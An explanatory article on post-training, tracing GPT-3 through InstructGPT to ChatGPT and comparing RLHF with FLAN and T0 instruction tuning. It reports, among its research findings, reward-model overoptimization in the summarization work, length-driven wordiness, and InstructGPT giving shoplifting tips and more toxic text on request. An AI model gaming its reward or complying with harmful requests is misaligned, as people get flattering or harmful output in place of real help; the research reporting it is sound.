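# What ChatGPT's success revealed about the value of post-training

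## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a written conversation. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which is software that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites some estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch, which made it the fastest-growing internet service up to then.

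Software developers had been able to use related OpenAI models since 2020, but the public had not responded to them as it did to ChatGPT. OpenAI later gave a model a comparatively cheap round of further training, which made it answer requests instead of merely continuing text, and put it on a web page where anyone could type to it. Many people in the industry concluded that the further training had brought out ability the model already had, and laboratories began to spend heavily on such training. Judging whether that conclusion is right requires some knowledge of how such a model is made.

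### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step with the longer text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a computer goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make each token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

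The story starts with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI described in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Its pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that the training took, was 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.

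This procedure does not specifically reward answering questions. On the web, a question may be followed by its answer or by another exam question, and a good predictor has to allow for both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers trained further. Both models received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which a lost frog leaps into a time machine and comes out on a starry night.

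GPT-3's output was a reasonable prediction, since a page with one writing assignment often has several. When the researchers pasted in a short program and asked what one of its variables was for, GPT-3 also continued the text, adding four multiple-choice options, A to D, as if the question came from a test. InstructGPT explained the variable. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers, gave a simpler example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if GPT-3 was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how the text would continue "on a random webpage".

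The researchers picked these examples and did not count how often each behaviour occurred. The examples also don't prove that GPT-3 was unable to write about frogs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it could handle requests about code and requests in other languages, but needed more careful prompting.

### Prompting

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. With a base model, the user needs to write a prompt whose most probable continuation is the text they want. The standard method is a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples of the task. To get a translation, the user writes several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and ends with an English sentence alone. The most probable continuation is then a French translation of that sentence. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens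 that GPT-3 could process at once. Prompting does not change the model's parameters.

GPT-3's scores, however, depend on how it is prompted. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right when the prompt held only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example, and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. Anyone who claims that later training improved a model therefore has to say how well the earlier model was prompted. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks it had met in pretraining. A similar question remains about the training that produced ChatGPT.

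Writing good prompts for GPT-3 took work. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to compare it with InstructGPT as fairly as possible, so two of them held a contest. Each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the better one in the experiment. A professional could do this for a product, but a casual visitor would not, and would reasonably conclude from GPT-3's failure to follow an instruction that it did not work.

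### Training after pretraining

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps and later used the same method, with small changes, for ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to provide the human data for InstructGPT.

The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on those pairs. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pretraining, except that the text to predict is always a helpful reply to a request. The researchers had to ask contractors to invent the earliest prompts because customers at the time rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

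The researchers next collected preference data, which are records of which response to a prompt a person judged better. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced several responses and a contractor ranked them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is trained to give higher numbers to the responses that contractors ranked higher. Once it works reasonably well, the reward model can score any number of new responses without the researchers paying contractors to rank them.

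The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts and required no human-written answers. The combination of rankings, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

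The reward model only approximates what people like, so a model trained hard enough to score well can drift towards responses that the reward model rates highly but people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its supervised starting point. The problem persisted, however, and OpenAI (2022) admitted in its launch post for ChatGPT that the chatbot was often too wordy. It blamed this partly on trainers who had preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

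Post-training took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9, or about 0.1% as much, and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, or about 1.6%. Those figures leave out the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues put the combined cost of data and computing, including failed and experimental runs, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

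### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered its language models through an API, which let developers' software send text to a model and receive the continuation. Customers could also try prompts by hand on a page called the Playground. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates the first instruction-following version there to January 2021, a year before InstructGPT became the default.

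| Date | Release | Training after pretraining | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Developers, through the API, for a long time from a waitlist |
| January 2021 | Early InstructGPT | Supervised fine-tuning | API customers, as a trial version |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT as the API's default | Training on contractors' answers and rankings | API customers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with conversations added to the data | Anyone with an account, free of charge, in a chat window |

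Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has drawn attention to the gap between the last two rows. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he says that "the model for ChatGPT" had been in the API for about ten months, and that he had expected some outside developer to build a chatbot on it. His wording is imprecise, since ChatGPT had its own round of training on conversations, in which trainers wrote both the user's lines and the assistant's. But a closely related model was certainly in the API. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in RLHF, but that the public's reaction had been totally different.

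OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, according to reporting quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it within five days. Willison (2025) also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that nobody there had been "that enamored" of the chatbot, which the company had decided that autumn to shelve before it changed its mind.

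Developers had used this family of models for months, but it drew a mass public only after further training and the addition of a chat window. The training can't simply be given the credit, because the table shows that the price, the form of the conversation and the set of people allowed in also changed between January and November 2022. Developers who wanted to offer their own chatbot also had to submit it to OpenAI for review before it went live. Access seems to have mattered a great deal across the industry. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* pointed out that, at the time of the launch, Google had its chat model LaMDA in limited testing only, and its sister company DeepMind was withholding another, Sparrow.

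InstructGPT was the API's default for ten months without attracting a mass audience, so it seems safe to infer that instruction-following alone, behind a service for programmers, was not enough. Whether the chat window alone would have been enough is harder to say, because the table has no row for an untuned base model in a free chat window. Altman's recollections offer evidence on both sides. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that GPT-3 had found a real market only in copywriting, but that developers kept chatting with the models in the Playground because they found it interesting, which suggests that people wanted conversation before any model had been trained for it. He also said that OpenAI had wanted a chatbot since before the API existed but had held off because the model was not good enough, and that the company's growing skill with RLHF was part of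 what changed. These are a chief executive's memories of a success, more than two years later, and they don't separate the causes.

User numbers cannot measure what post-training contributed. Measuring that requires a comparison that varies only the post-training and keeps the pretrained model and the manner of access fixed. Ouyang and colleagues had already run one. About 85% of the time, contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model it was built on.

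### Four readings of the episode

People who accept these facts still disagree about what post-training did. The best-known view is that it brought out abilities the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI offered this view in January 2022, when it wrote that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI argued that post-training could have taught the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

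A competing explanation is that ChatGPT's success came mostly from better pretraining. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, not on the original GPT-3 from 2020. Comparing ChatGPT with the original GPT-3 therefore reflects differences in pretraining as well as post-training.

Others hold that post-training changed the model's manner but left its ability roughly the same. They think the tuned model learned a format, a tone and the habit of replying, and that users and raters mistook better presentation for greater competence. If post-training instead elicited ability the model already had, tuned models should do better on tasks with right and wrong answers, whereas a change of manner should mainly affect which responses people say they like.

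The remaining view is that enough post-training of the right kind can also teach a model abilities that no prompt could practically have drawn out of it before. This view is compatible with any of the others as an account of 2022, because the results of training GPT-3 on a few tens of thousands of prompts do not establish what a much larger effort could do for a later model.

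## The InstructGPT experiment, in which raters preferred a small tuned model to GPT-3

The method behind InstructGPT came from an earlier OpenAI project on a much narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with language models trained to imitate the summaries people wrote for their own posts. They then applied RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries.

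The researchers evaluated each model by having people compare its summaries with those the posts' authors had written. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a given opponent. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on feedback, had a win rate of 61%, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

Some of that advantage came from length. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, and correcting for this lowered their win rates by about five percentage points. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and imitation. The feedback data also took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal quantity of carefully written summaries for the other models to imitate. Part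 of the remaining advantage may therefore come from better data rather than a better method.

The project also showed that training can go too far. As the researchers optimised harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people thought were worse. The InstructGPT team designed their own training with this danger in mind.

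### Contractors and prompts

Four of the researchers on the summary project later worked on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which applied the same method to almost any request OpenAI's customers might make. The team tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Applicants took a screening test in which they ranked responses and flagged sensitive texts. The researchers had done the same tasks and favoured applicants whose judgements matched theirs, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, so the contractors' preferences partly reflected the researchers' own. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino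 and Bangladeshi.

Most customer prompts came from people who had tried an early version of InstructGPT in the Playground. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. About 46% of the prompts in the reward model's data asked for a piece of writing, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

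| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts sent by customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of several responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The number of training items for supervised fine-tuning overstates the variety of the tasks. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several items from it by choosing different examples each time.

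After a single pass through the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the models began to get worse at predicting answers they had not seen. Researchers would normally stop there, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because the extra training improved both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings, despite the worse predictions.

### How the reward model learns from rankings

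For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking gave the researchers between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties. They trained the reward model to minimise this quantity, called a loss:

$$
\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]
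$$

In this formula, x is a prompt, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, and y_l is the one the contractor rejected. D is the set of all such comparisons, and E is the average over that set. θ is the reward model's parameters, and r_θ(x, y) is the score the model gives response y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of pairs among a prompt's K responses, K(K − 1)/2. Without dividing by it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

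The formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the contractor preferred a given response. If the reward model scores both responses equally, each has a 50% probability, and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response one point higher, that response's probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts θ to make confident mistakes rare. Because only differences between scores matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average.

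Each response in a ranking appears in several pairs, so the pairs overlap. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once, which also took less computation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

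### The objective for reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the language model answers customers' prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts its parameters to increase the following quantity:

$$
\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]
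$$

Here φ denotes the parameters of the language model being trained, and π_φ^RL(y | x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x. The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's current responses to them. The term r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score, which alone would push the model towards whatever scores best.

The term with β penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised model, which was the starting point for this stage. π^SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model would have written the same response. If both models are equally likely to write it, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The average of this logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers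 set β to 0.02, so a response that has become a thousand times more likely than it was under the supervised model loses only about 0.14 points of reward. Although the penalty on any one response is small, it still mattered, because contractors gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty a hundred times larger.

The last term repeats part of GPT-3's pretraining. D_pretrain is the text on which OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3, x is now a passage from that text, and π_φ^RL(x) is the probability the model assigns to the passage. Increasing this term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text while it learns to write responses the contractors prefer. The weight γ was 27.8, and the researchers used eight passages of pretraining text for every response the model wrote. They also trained versions with γ set to zero, but the name InstructGPT normally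 refers to the version that includes the pretraining term.

### What the raters preferred

In the researchers' main test, contractors compared different models' responses to the same prompt. They preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus three points. The most famous result is that they also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many. The published percentages for direct comparisons involve the large InstructGPT. The evidence for the small one is a chart of how often each model was preferred to the same model, the largest one that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The small InstructGPT won more often than the large GPT-3.

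The same chart shows roughly how much each step helped. GPT-3 alone did worst, GPT-3 with a good prompt did better, and supervised fine-tuning did better again. The large InstructGPT, which added the rankings and reinforcement learning, beat its supervised counterpart about 73% of the time. It also beat versions of GPT-3 that the team had tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of instruction tasks.

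GPT-3's good prompt came from a contest between two members of the team. Each submitted two candidate prefixes, which are texts placed before every request, and the winner was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest average score from the reward model. This favored GPT-3 in one respect, because the reward model was trained to predict the contractors' preferences. With the prefix, GPT-3 lost to the large InstructGPT 71% of the time, give or take four points, compared with 85% without it.

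The prefix reduced InstructGPT's lead over an even 50% split from 35 points to 21, or by two fifths. This is a rough measure because win rates don't subtract cleanly, but it suggests that a few hours of prompt-writing recovered a substantial part of the gain from training. GPT-3 must already have had whatever ability the prefix brought out, which fits OpenAI's claim that its training "unlocks" existing ability. The remaining 21 points are harder to interpret. One prefix had to serve every kind of request, from advertisements to summaries, so a longer search or a separate prompt for each task might have closed more of the gap, though it may be that no prompt could have closed it.

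### Testing the preference result

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so they might have preferred it because it matched their own taste. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group from the same two companies, without a screening test, and used none of their work for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group did.

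The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared. However, all of the contractors worked for the same two suppliers, so the result may not extend far beyond them.

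The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts often give the model an unfinished text to complete, such as a list of boys' names that breaks off after the number 3. The results barely changed, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is good evidence that the form of the request wasn't GPT-3's only problem, since otherwise GPT-3 should have caught up on prompts written in the form that suited it.

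Even with these checks, the raters had to guess from the text alone what the customer wanted, because they had not sent the prompts themselves. A customer who asked for a product description might care about a detail that no outsider would notice. The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees.

The raters also often disagreed. The original contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time and the separate group about 77%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two responses. If one response were always better and each rater independently identified it 84% of the time, two raters would agree on about 73% of pairs, and about one judgement in six would be wrong. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement on most comparisons, so it could not correct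 such errors individually. Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, which makes the overall win rates more trustworthy than any single comparison. But averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share or resolve disagreements between raters who want different things.

OpenAI also changed the contractors' instructions between training and testing. It told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore won by a somewhat different standard from the one used in training, which makes the result a little more impressive.

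### Preference, truth and skill

People can prefer a response that is no more accurate, so the researchers also measured several other qualities, including how often a model made things up in closed-domain tasks. In these tasks, such as summarizing an article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 invented content in 41% of its responses, and InstructGPT did so in 21%. Contractors made this judgement too, but it depended less on personal taste because they could check each response against the supplied text.

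Results on general truthfulness were more mixed. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to human graders, the larger InstructGPT models gave true and informative answers more often than GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which contractors had preferred to a model 135 times larger, did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 model of the same size from which OpenAI had made it. Two of the test's creators pointed out that its automatic metrics overstated the gains from reinforcement learning.

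The small model was also much worse than the large GPT-3 at tasks with definite answers. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the small InstructGPT got 55% of the questions right and the large GPT-3 got 78%, when neither saw any worked examples. On translation from French, they scored 26 and 39 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found an even wider gap when models had to use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, and GPT-3 with 175 billion succeeded 38.5% of the time. The largest InstructGPT, at 35.6%, did no better than the largest GPT-3.

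On the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, mostly for writing and ideas, raters preferred the small model's modest attempts at the task to more sophisticated text from GPT-3 that often didn't attempt it. Attempting the task is valuable to customers, but it is different from knowledge or skill, and a win rate alone doesn't distinguish them. The result therefore can't mean that feedback made the small model as capable as the large one.

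Some of the model's faults can be traced to what the raters rewarded. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors, including the cannonball's density, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions to raters to reward humility about what one knows.

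The training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed that instruction. When prompted to use offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also gave shoplifting tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, whereas GPT-3 only added more questions.

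### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some tasks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for performance lost in making a model behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because a large loss would give companies a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

The researchers found that scores fell on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and on DROP, which requires some counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. Scores for translation from French to English fell too. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP scores measure, from 0 to 100, how well the words of an answer match the correct one. The translation scores are BLEU scores.

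| Test | Worked examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | InstructGPT, with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

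Without pretraining text mixed into its tuning, the large model lost roughly a third of its SQuAD score and more than half of its DROP score when the prompt contained no examples. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and had little effect on which responses contractors preferred. With this change, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but its DROP score without examples rose only from 13.1 to 15.2.

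The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, a seemingly simpler way to keep the model close to where it started. Raising β to a hundred times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model sharply reduced its reward and still did not fully restore its old scores. The supervised model used as the anchor may already have lost some ability, but using the original GPT-3 instead gave similar results. The pretraining text itself seems to have made the difference.

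Part of the drop in benchmark scores after tuning did not reflect lost ability. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the large model scored 15.8 on DROP without examples in the prompt, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. Tuning may have changed the form of its answers, which matters because DROP compares them word for word with a short reference answer. The losses from reinforcement learning look more serious, because without the pretraining term they remained large even when the prompt included examples.

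### What the training cost

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took just under 1.8% of the computing OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Most of that was reinforcement learning, and a large part of it probably went to including pretraining text to counter the alignment tax, since the team reported that doing so at their chosen rate doubled the training time.

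That figure covers only the two successful training runs. It excludes training the reward model and searching for good settings, in which the team tried five learning rates just for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model. It also excludes the contractors' pay and the time of the researchers who screened them, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The customers' prompts cost OpenAI little because it already had customers using its API. A competitor without an API would have had to find realistic requests some other way.

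Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, for the time being, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They limited this claim to the kinds of tasks their customers brought. The limit is important because a customer who mainly needed translations, or answers drawn from documents, would still have done better with the large GPT-3 than with the small InstructGPT that raters preferred. The low price of alignment also assumes that someone has already paid to pretrain the model.

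## FLAN and T0, the earlier evidence for instruction tuning

InstructGPT needed people to write example answers and rank responses. In September and October 2021, months before OpenAI published that work, two other teams described instruction tuning, a way to train models to follow instructions without collecting either kind of data. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each stated as an instruction in ordinary language. The teams took the tasks from datasets that researchers had already built to test language software, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative.

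*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) described FLAN, a model made at Google using instruction tuning. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) described T0, a model made by a looser group with members at the AI company Hugging Face, Brown University and many other institutions.

### From dataset item to instruction

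Natural language inference is a standard test in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose an item in such a dataset has the premise "The girl is asleep on the train", the hypothesis "The girl is awake" and the label 2, which stands for a contradiction. The T0 team wrote templates to turn items like this into instructions. One template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and replaces the labels 0, 1 and 2 with "yes", "maybe" and "no". The model then trains on the question "If 'The girl is asleep on the train' is true, is it also true that 'The girl is awake'?" with the answer "no".

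One template converts every item in a dataset, so a little writing produces a lot of training data. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. The T0 team invited other researchers to contribute, and 36 people in eight countries did. Their collection had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when the team published. Some were quite inventive, such as one in which the writer poses as an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates and can be merged.

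Both teams wanted to know whether a model trained this way could follow instructions for a type of task it had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and removed a whole cluster from training before testing on it, because training on one set of trivia questions may help a model answer another. They also removed paraphrase datasets when testing natural language inference, since the two tasks are similar. Each test required a separately trained model, so FLAN is a family of models, each trained without the tasks used to test it.

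The T0 team trained one main model and kept four types of task out of its training. They chose natural language inference as one of the four because most people can do it without being taught. The FLAN and T0 teams both acknowledged that the boundaries between types of task are partly a matter of judgement.

### FLAN against GPT-3

FLAN started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the base model's pretraining corpus.

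The researchers then gave FLAN instructions with no worked examples, a setting known as zero-shot. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a somewhat larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten datasets it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. These counts use whichever template did best on separate development questions, so a user could expect somewhat worse results from an arbitrary wording.

GPT-3 also had different pretraining, so some of FLAN's lead may not come from tuning. FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, but FLAN's base model was already good at the task. Comparing FLAN with that base model is fairer, and the gains are still large. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021), Google's public announcement, reported an improvement over zero-shot prompting on 21 of the 25 tasks.

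FLAN did poorly on tasks that consist of finishing a sentence. On seven tests of common sense or pronoun reference, it beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues suggested that instructions are largely redundant when a task already looks like pretraining. This fits the elicitation view, because an unfinished sentence already gives a base model the cue it needs, but it doesn't prove it. Practice on dozens of tasks might also have taught the model something that carried over to new ones.

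The instructions themselves contributed to the result, beyond the practice on many tasks. When the researchers trained other versions on the same data with the instructions removed, or replaced by only the name of the dataset, those versions did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks. Adding more task clusters to the training also helped, except for the sentiment analysis cluster, and the gains had not levelled off by the seventh cluster.

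The effect of instruction tuning seemed to depend heavily on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models. On unfamiliar tasks, tuning improved the two largest, with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but made the three with 8 billion or fewer worse. They guessed that the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that instruction tuning was useful only to organisations able to train very large models.

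### T0, a much smaller model

T0's results contradicted that conclusion within weeks. With 11 billion parameters, T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from the four types of task kept out of its training. The T0 team reported the median score across all their prompt templates for each dataset, so the comparison did not depend on picking T0's best wording. The published GPT-3 results used a single prompt per dataset. T0 also outscored the same model without instruction tuning on all 11 datasets.

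The difference in size exaggerates the contrast between T0 and GPT-3. T0's base model, a version of Google's T5, had been pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. It was also pretrained differently, first to fill in words removed from a text and only later to continue a text.

Sanh and colleagues thought this kind of pretraining might explain why tuning helped their models, including one with only 3 billion parameters, when it had harmed Google's model with 8 billion. They also suggested that their more varied templates might be the reason. T0 already improved a good deal on its base model with one template per dataset, and with an average of 5.7 templates its median score rose further on 8 of the 11 datasets. The researchers left it to others to find out which explanation was right.

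They also tested how much GPT-3's performance depended on wording by giving it ten differently worded prompts for RTE, an inference test, through OpenAI's API. The wording from OpenAI's own paper scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They ran this check on only one dataset.

Instructions could also hurt T0's performance. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage, T0's median score rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers deleted the instructions and left only the passage to continue. The model was evidently better at this task than its score with instructions suggested.

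### Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5

In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Google researchers created Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, on a much larger task collection. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the collection had 1,836 tasks and that Flan-PaLM improved on PaLM by an average of 9.4%. The tasks came from 473 datasets, about eight times as many as the first FLAN used.

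According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, most of the improvement came from tuning on the first 282 tasks, and the remaining 1,500 or so added little. The training data also included nine datasets with step-by-step answers, known as chain of thought, which markedly improved the model's reasoning. Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when the prompt contained five worked examples.

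The team tuned T5 models on the same collection and released them as Flan-T5. Hyung Won Chung, one of the researchers, wrote that every model, from 80 million to 540 billion parameters, had benefited. The harm that Wei and colleagues had seen in small models therefore seems specific to their setup.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tuning data | What the developers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | September 2021 | 137 billion | 62 datasets | Code for building the training data |
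| T0 | October 2021 | 11 billion, with a smaller version of 3 billion | 39 datasets | Models and templates |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 540 billion | 1,836 tasks | No model |
| Flan-T5 | October 2022 | Up to 11 billion | 1,836 tasks | Models |

### OpenAI's comparison

By late 2021, published evidence showed that a small amount of tuning made a language model much better at following instructions on tasks with right and wrong answers. The choice of tasks is part of the reason nobody turned this work into a ChatGPT. OpenAI tested this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data and another on about a million from the T0 data, then compared both with InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers.

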